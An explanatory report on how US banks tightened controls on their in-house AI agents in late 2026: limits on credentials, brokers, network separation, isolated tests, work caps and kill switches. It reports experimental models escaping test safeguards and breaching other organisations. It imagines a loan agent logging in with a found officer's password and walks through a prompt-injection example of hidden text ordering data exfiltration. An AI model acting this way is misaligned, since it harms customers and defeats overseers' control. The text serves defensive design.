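# How US banks restricted their own AI agents, as reported in November 2026

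## What Reuters reported and what prompted the restrictions

By November 2026, several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on the AI agents they had built for their own use. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses tools and other systems to finish a task. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), published on 23 November, is the main account of the banks' measures and relies largely on unnamed people in banking and industry. They described the tightening as a reaction to an incident in July, when experimental models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into other organizations' systems during testing.

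### AI agents in banks

Most bank software follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. A payment program checks the balance and account number, then sends the money or rejects the payment. Given the same inputs, it does the same thing every time. A chatbot is less predictable, but it only returns text, and a person decides what to do with it.

An agent works in a loop. Someone gives it a goal, and its model proposes a first step, such as looking up a customer's file. A surrounding program carries out that step and passes the result back to the model, which proposes the next one. The loop runs until the model signals that the task is finished or something stops it. According to the consultancy Deloitte, a standalone model typically answers a prompt, while an agent determines its own approach toward a goal. *US banks tighten restrictions on AI agents over security concerns* (Attal, 2026),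 a retelling of the Reuters report for Syria's state news agency, notes that an agent can also deal with several systems at once.

Nobody can check an agent's whole sequence of steps in advance because the steps aren't written out beforehand. Because the agent acts through live systems, a bad step can have consequences before anyone reads about it. To get into those systems, the agent needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove its identity. Permissions determine what that identity may read, change or start.

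An in-house agent is one that a bank builds and runs for its own work, usually on a model bought from an AI company. All the major US banks use agents of some kind, according to The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), another retelling of the Reuters report. The article lists their uses as wealth management, payments, transactions and other corporate functions.

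Concrete descriptions of individual agents are rarer. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report of 30 June 2025, described two types that BNY, the New York bank, had at the time. The first looked for vulnerabilities in the company's systems, wrote code to patch them and asked a human manager for approval. The second validated payment instructions. Some of the "digital employees" in that report had their own company logins, though BNY's agents did not have broad access to company-wide information.

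### An illustration: the loan agent

In this invented example, a mid-sized bank has built an agent to prepare small-business loans. A bakery applies for $80,000 to buy an oven. The agent reads the application, fetches the bakery's tax returns from the bank's document store, orders a credit report from an outside bureau and compares the revenue on the form with the deposits in the bakery's account. The lease is missing, so the agent emails the bakery's owner for a copy. It then drafts a recommendation and enters it in the loan system. If the bank approves the loan, a payment instruction releases the money.

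The harm the loan agent could do depends on the step. Reading a tax return exposes private data but changes nothing. An email sent to the wrong customer is hard to take back. A false entry in the loan system can mislead the officer who relies on it, and a wrong payment instruction loses money. The payment system is a critical system, meaning its failure or misuse would stop the bank's essential work or cost it money.

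If the link to the credit bureau fails, a conventional program would stop and show an error message. The loan agent still has its goal, and the model may propose another way to reach it. The agent could repeat the request thousands of times and run up a bill, or take an out-of-date credit report from another file. It could also find a loan officer's password in a shared folder and use it to log in to a second bureau. The activity record, the log of what an agent did, when, and with which credential, would then attribute the login to the officer instead of the agent.

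In each case, the agent completes a file in a way that nobody had blocked. This can happen without an attacker or a malicious model.

### The October blocks on outside agents

Customers can also give third-party agents access to their bank accounts, often by sharing their logins. The bank did not build these agents and has no control over their design.

In October 2026 some of the largest US banks barred outside AI agents. JPMorgan Chase told analysts on 13 October that it would not let such agents act in customers' accounts, according to a CNBC report cited in *The Insider Problem* (Brown, 2026). Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, called this access "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". An agent could still read some data, such as a balance, through a connecting service like Plaid, but it could not send money or pay a bill.

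Citigroup and Bank of America took similar positions the same week, according to *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Citigroup barred third-party agents from logging in to accounts or making transactions directly on its digital platforms. Its customers could still authorise limited, read-only access through some open-banking providers, companies that pass on account data at a customer's request. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wanted a human to authorise any transfer before money leaves an account, and the bank was drawing up rules on who is responsible for a payment that an agent authorised. Moynihan only hinted that the bank was already restricting access, but sources confirmed to Reuters that the limits were in place, according to *AI丨花旗美銀限制智能體存取客戶帳戶 防存款自動流失*, from the Hong Kong financial daily 信報財經新聞.

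The problem continued after the blocks. On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that unvetted agents were getting into US bank accounts and that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and others were rushing to contain the risk.

Banks cited safety, but they also had a commercial reason to keep outside agents away. In September Meta had released Muse, a personal agent, and banks told regulators they feared such software would move customers' idle cash to accounts with better rates. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said US checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, while the accounts an agent might choose pay between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them roughly $47 billion a year, 财联社 reports.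 JPMorgan was meanwhile piloting its own agent, Smart Cash, which predicts a customer's cash flow and moves money, as Brown notes.

Banks don't have that motive for restricting their own agents. These restrictions slow down software the banks have paid for and protect no deposits, so they are better evidence that banks are worried about the agents themselves. A bank can block an outside agent at the login page, but an in-house agent needs some access to be useful, so the bank has to decide how much to give it.

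### The July incident and the banks' reviews

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models got past the safeguards around their tests and gained access to systems at OpenAI, other organizations, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Reuters reported that the hack compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. On 29 July, it also reported an executive's statement that OpenAI's agent had compromised a customer at a second technology firm.

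Failures at AI companies matter to banks because banks' own agents usually run on models from such companies. A bank writes the surrounding program and decides which systems to connect, but it did not train the model and sees little of how the supplier tested it. JPMorgan Chase wrote in comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, that sound governance of agent systems from outside suppliers may depend on what those suppliers are able and willing to disclose.

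After the incident, several large and mid-sized banks assembled internal teams to study how the OpenAI models had bypassed their restrictions, assess whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses, and recommend further protections. The News International describes this assignment but does not report what the teams found.

No bank was reported to have been affected. *Bancos estadounidenses crean ‘interruptores de emergencia’ para frenar agentes de IA* (2026), a retelling in the Mexican newspaper Tribuna, also says that no bank had suffered a similar attack. The banks therefore adopted the restrictions as a precaution after an accident in another industry.

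One source told Reuters that the Hugging Face incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest AI models and led to tighter limits on the credentials, activities and systems available to in-house agents. The reported chilling effect concerns the newest models, which a bank can hold back while still running agents built on older ones. The claim rests on that one source, with no figure for how many projects banks delayed or for how long. Agents remained in use at all the major banks, so any general effect was on the pace of adoption.

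The only named expert in the retellings is Naresh Raheja, an independent specialist in AI risk management who used to work at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks. Raheja said that banks were putting much more weight on monitoring agents once they are in use, because agents can show "behaviors after deployment that were not identified during testing and validation". Banks have long validated models, such as credit scores, before using them. If Raheja is right, validation is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave, and banks have to rely more on limits that hold whatever the model does.

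### The reported measures

The restrictions and their vocabulary draw on ordinary bank security. Identity and access management is the bank's central process for issuing, reviewing and withdrawing credentials and permissions. A test environment is a copy of the bank's systems that staff use for trials, separate from the systems that run daily banking. Human sign-off means that a named person must approve an agent's action before it takes effect. A kill switch quickly disconnects an agent from other systems and stops its work. A backup process is how people or other software carry on the task while the agent is off.

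The table lists the measures for in-house agents and the number of sources behind each. "Under way" means that the reports describe banks as taking the measure now, though a bank may have finished putting the rule in place or may still be rolling it out.

| Reported measure | Sources | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems | Four | Under way |
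| Improving the ability to spot and stop harmful activity | Four | Under way |
| Separating agents from other technology and restricting their access | Two | Reinforced |
| Bringing agents into identity and access management | Two | Existing programs, now extended to agents |
| Restricting agents' credentials and the activities and systems open to them | Two | Under way |
| Keeping test environments isolated from daily banking systems | Two | Under way |
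| Limiting how long an agent can keep working | One | Under way |
| Keeping passwords and records beyond agents' reach | One | Already existed in part; reinforced |
| Making backup plans in case a bank has to shut an agent down | One | Plans under way; backup processes in testing |
| Detecting an agent that uses a human employee's credentials | Four, according to Tribuna | Under study |
| Kill switches that also identify any processes an agent created | Four, according to Tribuna | Under review |
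| Limiting how much work an agent can do | No count given | Under way |
| Treating agents like employees, with defined credentials, permissions and limits | No count given | Under way |
| Checking whether an agent's actions had human approval | No count given | Under way |

Retellings of the Reuters report differ on the status of the kill switches. Tribuna says banks are implementing them, while The News International, whose text otherwise stays close to Reuters' wording, says banks are "reviewing" them. "Reviewing" is the safer reading. A bank that is reviewing kill switches may already have one or may still be deciding whether to build one. The outlets differ similarly on agents that use human credentials. Tribuna says banks are developing ways to detect them, while The News International says banks are studying how to do so.

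Some of the access controls predate the July incident. The News International reports that banks have since tested, reinforced or extended them, but it doesn't distinguish the old controls from the new. The clearest example is that banks separate agents from passwords, activity records and critical security controls, which strengthens existing safeguards against an agent altering the evidence of its own actions.

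### What the source counts mean

When Reuters attributes a measure to "two of the sources", those two belong to the same small group as the four sources for the broadest claims, so adding up the rows would count the same people several times. It is unclear whether the same two people were the sources for every measure attributed to two.

Reuters' four sources could be describing practice at many banks or at only a few. They came from banking and from industry more widely, so each might work at one bank, or might supply or advise several and know each of them less well. The phrase "a number of U.S. banks" does not narrow this down, and nothing indicates what share of the country's banks have imposed any of these restrictions.

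The News International and Attal name no bank. Tribuna names JPMorgan, but only for a software fault, as an example of the pressure on banks to patch vulnerabilities faster. None of the three ties a measure to a particular bank, so an outsider cannot ask a bank to confirm it or compare it with that bank's published policy. JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America spoke openly about outside agents in October, but their statements do not show how they restrict their own agents, so they cannot be used to identify the unnamed banks.

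The retellings also don't add independent confirmation, because all of them go back to the one Reuters report. Copying can introduce errors too, as when Attal wrongly gives the former OCC official's surname as Rajagopalan. The retellings are useful for the details they preserve, such as which functions have backup processes in testing.

Within those limits the report is believable. Banks have good reason to restrict software that can reach their payment systems, and most of the measures extend existing staff rules to agents. The best-sourced claim is the general one that some banks are limiting what their agents can reach and improving their ability to stop harmful activity. Details such as limits on working time depend on one person. Practices probably also vary considerably between banks. JPMorgan Chase told the Financial Stability Board that many practices for governing agents "remain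 nascent" and that the industry does not yet apply them uniformly.

It is unclear how much of the tightening the July incident caused. Reuters calls the scrutiny of in-house agents a reaction to it, but also writes that banks had already been cracking down on how those agents function. BNY was limiting its agents' access and requiring a manager's approval for code repairs a year earlier. Federal bank supervisors were asking lenders about access limits, human oversight and kill switches in June 2026, before the incident (The Daily Record, 2026). *OCC gives examiners a six-pillar playbook for bank super intelligence use* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that in November the OCC gave its examiners a framework that covers agents. The incident at Hugging Face probably sped up work that banks had already begun and gave their review teams a real case to test it against.

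## Limiting agents' credentials and permissions

According to The News International, banks now treat agents more like employees. A new loan officer gets a manager, a login and access to the systems the job requires. The bank adjusts that access if the officer changes jobs and closes the login when the officer leaves. Under the same rules, each agent has a named person responsible for it, its own identity in the bank's systems, and access only to what its task needs.

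An agent needs tighter limits than a person doing the same work. Banks often give officers more access than they use and rely on training, judgment and the threat of dismissal to prevent misuse, but that threat doesn't deter an agent. An agent can also make thousands of requests in the time an officer makes one, and its behavior may change suddenly when the bank switches to a newer model.

### From registration to withdrawal

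Banks already use identity and access management for staff and ordinary software. The steps below apply the general method to the invented loan agent and do not describe any one bank.

The bank first registers the agent, recording its purpose, its model and tools, and a human owner, such as the head of small-business lending. The owner has to justify every permission the agent holds. An unregistered agent that a team built as an experiment can keep running after the team has moved on.

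The agent then gets its own identity, not shared with any person or other agent. Systems can apply different rules to the agent and to staff, and the activity record shows which of them did what. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, whose aims include separating agent identities from human ones.

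Next, the owner chooses the smallest set of permissions the agent needs to do its job, a principle security engineers call least privilege. An engineer can list what a conventional program needs by reading its code, but the owner has to estimate what an agent needs. One way is to run the agent in a test environment, note which permissions it uses and grant only those. If the agent later needs more, the owner decides whether to allow it.

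An access service, separate from the agent, enforces permissions by checking who is making each request, what they want to do, and to which record. A check at login is too weak because it establishes only who logged in. 이 (2026), a South Korean lawyer, writes in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a column on corporate AI agents, that a valid login does not guarantee that the work done under it is legitimate.

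The owner also reviews the permissions at set intervals and removes those the agent no longer uses. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditing and security, says a company should reassess its controls whenever it updates the model, connects a new tool, changes the agent's prompt or widens its mandate. He says riskier changes should get a more thorough review.

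When the task ends, the bank disables the agent's identity, cancels any tokens it has issued and changes any passwords the agent could have seen. Disabling the identity alone may not be enough, since some systems accept a token until it expires.

### The reported changes

Two of Reuters' sources said banks were cutting agents' credentials and narrowing what agents are authorized to do and which systems they can use. Two described moving agents into existing access programs, and one described keeping passwords out of agents' reach. These changes are under way, but the reports don't say how many credentials or permissions the banks have withdrawn.

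Removing a credential shuts an agent out of a system, while reducing its permissions limits what it can do inside one. Suppose the loan agent can log in to the document store, the loan system and a database of all the bank's customers. If the bank removes the database login, the agent can no longer access the database. The agent still needs its login to the loan system, but the bank can allow it only to add a draft there instead of editing any entry.

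That banks moved agents into their existing access programs suggests that some agents had been running outside them. Pilot projects often start that way, with a developer's own key or an account that several applications share. Nobody reviews such access on a schedule or is responsible for closing it. Banks probably have to bring agents into these programs first, because they can't reduce permissions they haven't listed.

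### Using a system without seeing its password

The loan agent needs a password to get a credit report from the credit bureau. The simplest design puts the password in the agent's instructions. The model then handles it like any other text and might copy it into an email, a draft or a log. Someone who manipulates the model could also get it to reveal the password.

A bank can avoid this by giving the password to a separate service, often called a broker:

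1. The agent asks the broker for the bakery's credit report.
2. The broker confirms the agent's identity and checks that it may order this report.
3. The broker fetches the password from an encrypted store and sends the request to the bureau.
4. The bureau returns the report, and the broker passes it to the agent without the password.

The other common design uses short-lived tokens. The program around the model proves its identity to a token service, which issues a token that works for perhaps ten minutes and for one kind of request. Anyone who steals the token can use it only for that kind of request until it expires. The program should still keep the token out of the text that the model reads, because many systems accept a token from anyone who presents it.

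Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's paper, proposes combining the two ideas for agents that write software. Its design treats the agent as untrusted and runs it in a container, a sealed-off environment for a program. A second container runs a hardened broker, and a third holds the privileged program that carries out approved actions. The agent receives its permissions as leases.

If the loan agent may order credit reports, anyone who gains control of the agent can order them too without seeing the password, because the broker supplies it each time. The broker therefore has to enforce narrow permissions as well as hide the password.

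### The loan agent's permissions

This table applies least privilege to the loan agent.

| Action | What the agent may do | What the bank denies | What the denial prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read application | Open the applications assigned to it | Opening other files; changing what the applicant wrote | Exposing another customer's tax returns; raising the stated revenue so that the file passes |
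| Read credit file | Order a report on a current applicant from one bureau | Reports on anyone else; use of other bureaus | Searching the finances of people who never applied; opening accounts with suppliers the bank hasn't approved |
| Write recommendation | Save a draft in the loan system | Marking a loan as approved; editing a past decision | Passing off the agent's opinion as the bank's decision; rewriting the history of a loan |
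| Release funds | Nothing | Every payment instruction | Paying out $80,000 because of a misread document |

If the connection to the credit bureau fails and the model proposes trying a second bureau, the access service refuses because the agent's identity doesn't have that permission. The surrounding program should then hand the file to a loan officer. Otherwise, the model may keep proposing ways around the refusal.

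The denials also create work for staff. If the agent can't open last year's application from the same bakery, an officer has to find it. If that happens often, the agent saves little time, and its owner comes under pressure to grant it broad access. A better response is to add only the missing permission, such as reading earlier applications from the same customer.

### Where the limits fail

Two permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. The loan agent reads tax returns to check the bakery's revenue and sends email to ask for the missing lease, so it can email a tax return to anyone. The bank can prevent this by allowing messages only to the address on the application and blocking attachments.

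An agent that can't release funds can still cause a bank to send money to the wrong person. If the agent is allowed to correct account numbers on loan applications, it could enter a wrong number and recommend the loan, and the officer who approves it may then send the money to a stranger. Banks have long guarded against this among staff by barring the person who sets up a payee from also approving the payment. With agents, the rule has to cover groups of them, because two agents that exchange messages can combine their permissions.

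Ordinary control tests can miss such combinations because, as Dimitriadis told Daly, they check individual steps, such as whether a payment matches an authorization. For agents, auditors also need to test the whole sequence of actions, "including the unexpected paths".

An agent can also get broad access through an employee's account. Suppose a bank lets the loan agent work through a loan officer's account because that is quicker to set up. Over 12 years the officer has worked in mortgages, collections and two branches, and has kept some access from each job. The agent now has all of it. One source warns against connecting an administrator's whole account to an agent for convenience, because it increases the damage when something goes wrong.

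Delegation is safer. The agent keeps its own identity, and each request also names the officer the agent is working for. The access service allows the request only if both the agent's and the officer's permissions cover it. This prevents the agent from using the officer's old mortgage access and stops the officer from using the agent to reach files that are closed to the officer.

Credentials left in files undermine all of these rules. Staff put passwords in spreadsheets and developers leave keys in scripts, where an agent with permission to search a shared folder can find them without breaking any rule. If the agent then logs in as an officer, the access service gives it the officer's permissions, so banks are studying how to detect such logins. Banks can address the cause by removing passwords from shared folders and replacing the exposed ones, but a large bank has many folders to search.

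An outsider can take over an agent that holds valid access. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an applicant could add a line of white text to a lease telling the agent to send its customer list to an outside address. The model receives both the lease and the bank's instructions as text, so it may follow the hidden instructions as well as the bank's. The agent would then make the request with its own valid credential, so checking the credential would not reveal the attack.

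A bank can add an instruction telling the model to ignore such text, but the model may not obey it. The column recommends limits in the surrounding systems that hold even when the model is fooled. An agent that summarizes documents does not need the full customer list or permission to send data to arbitrary addresses. The column also advises separating permission to view from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send.

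### The AI tool in the Binance theft

An outsider can also control an AI tool by taking over the computer of an employee who uses it. This may have happened at Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange rather than a US bank, from which thieves took about $6.3 billion in October 2026. Binance's own AI tool helped the attackers move through its systems.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's cryptocurrency wallet team, while looking for an AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* (Landymore, 2026). By then the attackers had learned who worked on the team.

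In September someone posing as a project director approached another engineer with a job offer. After two interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer. Landymore reports that code hidden in the assignment replaced a real development tool with a version that took commands from the attackers.

On 20 October, working from a computer they had already compromised, the attackers used one of Binance's own AI tools to get into the machines of two wallet developers, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). On one machine they found a token with permission to deploy containers on Binance's systems, EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports. They emptied the wallets on 29 October. In one set of transfers, they moved 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency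 XRP out of five wallets in four minutes.

The thieves apparently never obtained the wallets' private keys, which authorize transfers. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October that the attacker had got into a service container and submitted unauthorized withdrawals, and that it had found no evidence of a leaked key. According to the later report, the intrusion had reached the internal service that signs transfers. If that account is right, the theft shows the weakness of a broker on a large scale, because the thieves could get the service to use a key they never saw.

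Much less is known about the AI tool. Binance has not said publicly which tool it was, what it could do or whose credentials it used. The attackers may have tricked its model, or used the tool as the engineer could have. It is therefore unclear whether the tool was an agent. Accounts also differ on whether there was one tool or several. The account of the break-in so far rests on Binance's own investigation. The company says that an independent review will follow, and is withholding some technical details so that other attackers can't use them, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı*.

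*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, published in The Jerusalem Post on 13 November, quotes Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore. Segal said the only new element was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. The other steps were familiar: a tampered installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, a reused credential and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. He also called the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

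Segal worked from public information, and his company sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in attacks through fake interviews. But his list fits the published facts better than the explanation in Landymore's headline, that employees were "vibe coding", or having AI write their code. The June download exposed names, and the computer used in October was compromised through the fake job.

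Two items on Segal's list, the reused credential and the broad permission, are ordinary failures of access management. The attackers broke into the wallet developers' computers nine days before the theft. A token that expired within minutes would have been much less useful to them, although they might have been able to request a new one from a computer they controlled. A narrower deployment permission might have prevented them from reaching the signing service.

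Binance has since rebuilt the wallet system and its internal AI tools, EconoTimes reports. It also withdrew credentials and tokens connected to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026).

### NIST's proposal on agent identity

Banks have no settled standard for managing an agent's identity. The NIST paper from February 2026 proposes a project to work out how to do this with existing identity standards. NIST would build examples in its laboratories with commercially available products and publish a practice guide. The paper is a draft for comment, so it imposes no duties on banks. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session on 10 November about the feedback and NIST's next steps.

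Booth and colleagues are considering several standards that correspond to steps in access management:

- OAuth sets rules for issuing and protecting access tokens. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools and data, already uses it to authorize agents.
- SPIFFE gives running software a cryptographic identity, which could let an agent prove what it is without a stored password.
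- SCIM automates the creation, updating and removal of identities across many systems, so a bank could withdraw an agent's access everywhere at once.
- Next Generation Access Control decides each request from the attributes of the user and the data, and can change its rules when an event occurs.

The project would also link each agent to the user it acts for, log its actions under its own identity, and track where its instructions and data came from. Tracking these sources could help block prompt injection. For example, if the loan agent's request to send out a customer list traces back to a line in an applicant's lease, the access service could refuse it on that basis.

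In the paper, NIST asks the public several questions about the failures described above, including how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds. It also asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task. Temporary identities would leave less for a thief to reuse, but a bank would have to connect many of them to see what one agent had done over a month.

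The project covers agents that organizations run themselves, including banks' in-house agents. It excludes outside agents from untrusted sources for now, though later work may cover them. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is working with other standards bodies on digital credentials that people can store and share. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, told Daly that an agent could use these credentials to show that a verified person had authorized it to do particular things within set limits.

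## Separating agents from critical systems and limiting their work

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions, for example by ordering hundreds of credit reports. So banks are also restricting which systems an agent can reach, how long it can run and how much it can do. An agent can still misuse its access within these limits, but the bank can work out in advance how much damage it could do.

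Four of Reuters' sources described separating agents from critical systems. Two described firmer separation from other technology, two described isolated test environments, and one described time limits. The News International reports the cap on work but doesn't give a source count. All five measures are under way. Neither Reuters nor the retellings give figures for the limits, so the loan agent's numbers below are invented.

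### Separation from critical systems

An agent separated from a critical system has no connection to it, so the agent's requests never reach the system, whereas a permission check refuses requests after they arrive. Banks can create this separation by dividing their network into segments and connecting the segments through a gateway that passes only approved traffic.

The loan agent would run in its own segment. The gateway would connect it to the document store, the loan system and the broker that orders credit reports, but would block and record any attempt to contact the payment system. The block works even if the agent has found a payment officer's password, because the agent can't reach the login page. It also protects the bank if someone grants the agent a payment permission by mistake. The gateway has to run on equipment that the agent can't change.

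Reuters does not specify the "other technology" that banks are separating from agents. It could include databases and servers that agents share with other software. Even without contacting the payment system, the loan agent could disrupt payments by repeating a search thousands of times and slowing down a database they share. The bank can prevent this by running the agent on separate servers with a read-only copy of the data. However, a copy made overnight won't include the deposit the bakery made this morning.

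Errors can still pass through the connections that remain after an agent is separated from critical systems. The loan agent's draft goes into the loan system, and an approved loan leads to a payment. A gateway can reject a draft with a missing field or an amount above a set limit, but the bank needs a person to judge whether the bakery should get the loan.

Some agents, such as BNY's agent for validating payment instructions, can't do their jobs without a link to a critical system. A bank can make such a link very narrow by sending the agent a copy of each instruction and accepting only "pass" or "hold" in return, with an ordinary program carrying out the decision. The agent then can't change an amount or create a payment. It could still halt the bank's work by holding every payment, so the bank should also cap the number of holds.

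JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, a letter of 22 July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, suggests that firms consider limiting an agent's contact with data sources, other systems and other agents to what is "safe and necessary for the agent's approved purpose". For riskier or more independent agents, it also suggests considering network segmentation and containment boundaries. The bank opposes making any particular technical control compulsory in all cases. The letter describes a framework that JPMorgan is still building for more advanced agents, so it doesn't show that these limits are in force.

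### Isolated test environments

Banks know least about how an agent will behave when they are trying out new models and tools in test environments. The July incident also began in testing. Reuters does not explain what its two sources meant by "isolated".

A test environment can look separate, with its own servers and its own copy of the loan system, and still share something with daily operations:

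- **A shared network.** Requests from the test environment can reach live systems, so the bank is relying on every live system to refuse them.
- **A shared software store.** If test and live systems install programs from the same store, and the test side can change what is in it, a change made during a trial can end up in daily operations.
- **Shared credentials.** If a key works in both places, a live system can't distinguish a trial request from a real one. A payment made by a test agent would be a real payment.

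Real customer data creates a similar problem, because a leak from the test environment would then expose real people.

A test environment is isolated if an agent could gain full control of everything in it without affecting the bank's daily operations. Staff could then wipe the environment and start again. Isolation requires a separate network, separate credentials that live systems reject, and a software store that the test environment can read but not change. Staff should move finished software into daily operations through a separate review.

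The bank also has to block outside connections, because the OpenAI models reached other organizations' systems from their tests. Reuters' sources mentioned only isolation from daily banking systems, so it is unclear whether banks have also restricted internet access.

Isolation makes tests less realistic. The loan agent would work on invented applications and get its credit reports from a program that imitates the bureau. That program may never fail the way the real bureau does, so staff may not see how the agent reacts to such a failure. A bank can partly make up for this by starting the agent on a few real applications with very low limits, then raising the limits as evidence accumulates.

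### Limits on time and work

A time limit stops an agent from running indefinitely after something goes wrong. In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, an opinion article in the trade newspaper American Banker, Galletti (2026) warns that an agent's unexpected action can create weaknesses that are hard to spot in real time, and that the problems can compound if the agent keeps acting.

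Reuters' one source said only that banks limit "how long agents can keep working", which could mean a limit on continuous operation or on total working time. Attal describes it as a limit on how long agents can operate continuously, which is the looser rule if an agent may start again after a break.

A work cap limits how much an agent can do. According to The News International, it is meant to reduce both the cost and the potential damage if an agent goes wrong. These two aims require measuring different things. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, so a token cap limits the bill. But it does little to prevent damage, because an agent can send a harmful email with very few tokens.

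The table shows how a bank could set up the counters for the loan agent.

| What the bank counts | Where it enforces the limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | The service that starts and stops agents | The service ends the run and passes unfinished files to an officer |
| All actions | The gateway between the agent and other systems | The gateway refuses further requests |
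| Emails sent | The mail server | The server holds further messages for an officer |
| Credit reports ordered | The broker that holds the bureau password | The broker refuses further orders |
| Tokens | The connection to the AI company's model | The connection closes, so the agent can't plan another step |

These counters are all separate from the agent. If the bank only told the model to stop after 200 actions, the model could miscount or fail to follow the instruction.

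American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes a warning that taking AI offline in the middle of payments or fraud screening, with no fallback, is itself an operational incident. The article suggests first slowing the AI down, then restricting what it can do, then bringing in a person, and only then stopping it completely. The loan agent could, for example, slow down at 150 actions and stop at 200. JPMorgan's letter also recommends checking whether an agent can avoid repeated retries and pause or hand over its work when it can't continue safely.

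Some banks limit AI use mainly to save money. Computer Weekly reports that DBS, a Singapore bank, lets only its marketing department generate video with AI, within a budget, because giving all 40,000 employees access would greatly increase token use. A cap like this might also limit damage, but the bank sets it according to what it is willing to spend.

### A bound on harmful actions

A simple formula gives the largest number of harmful actions an agent can take in one run:

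**N ≤ the smaller of r × min(T, D) and W**

Here *r* is the agent's maximum rate of action, *T* is the time limit, *D* is the time from the first harmful action until the bank detects the problem and stops the agent, and *W* is the work cap. The agent can do harm only until the time limit ends the run or the bank stops it, whichever comes first. The most actions it could take in that period is the period multiplied by *r*, or *W* if that is lower.

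Suppose the loan agent is limited to 60 minutes and 200 actions. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Maximum rate | Time to detect and stop | Rate × shorter time | Most harmful actions | Limit that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime, staff watching | 10 a minute | 5 minutes | 10 × 5 = 50 | 50 | Detection |
| Overnight, fast agent | 10 a minute | 480 minutes | 10 × 60 = 600 | 200 | Work cap |
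| Overnight, slow agent | 2 a minute | 480 minutes | 2 × 60 = 120 | 120 | Time limit |

During the day, shortening the time limit slightly would have no effect, because staff stop the agent long before it reaches the limit. The bank would do better to shorten the five minutes staff take to stop it. For the fast agent at night, the time limit would matter only if it were below 20 minutes, while halving the work cap would halve the possible harm. For the slow agent, the bank could shorten the time limit or reduce the rate further.

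Lower limits also reduce the amount of useful work an agent can do. If an ordinary loan file takes 40 actions, an agent capped at 200 actions per run can finish five files, while one capped at 100 would finish two and stop halfway through the third.

The formula counts actions but doesn't measure the harm each one can do. If one email exposes one customer's tax return, 200 emails expose at most 200 returns. But if one action can export a list of 5,000 customers, 200 actions could expose a million records. The bank therefore needs separate caps on the most harmful actions, such as 10 emails per run, and on the number of records an action can return. Separating the agent from critical systems also helps because it makes some of the worst actions impossible.

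The bound also assumes that the bank counts every action the agent causes. If the loan agent can start a second agent with its own cap, the two together can take 400 actions. The bank should count the second agent's actions toward the first agent's cap. An action can also do harm after the agent has stopped, for example when an officer relies on a false entry a week later.

### The cost for long tasks

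A bank gives up more by strictly limiting its AI agents as they become able to do longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks AI can do with the "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In a January post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then a current model from the AI company Anthropic, at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a wide margin of error from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. METR's update of 20 November,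 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

These are hours of skilled human work, and the agent's running time may be much shorter. METR times people working from the same instructions it gives the agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the measure is not how long an agent can act on its own. METR's January post notes that when AI models solve tasks, they are usually much faster than people.

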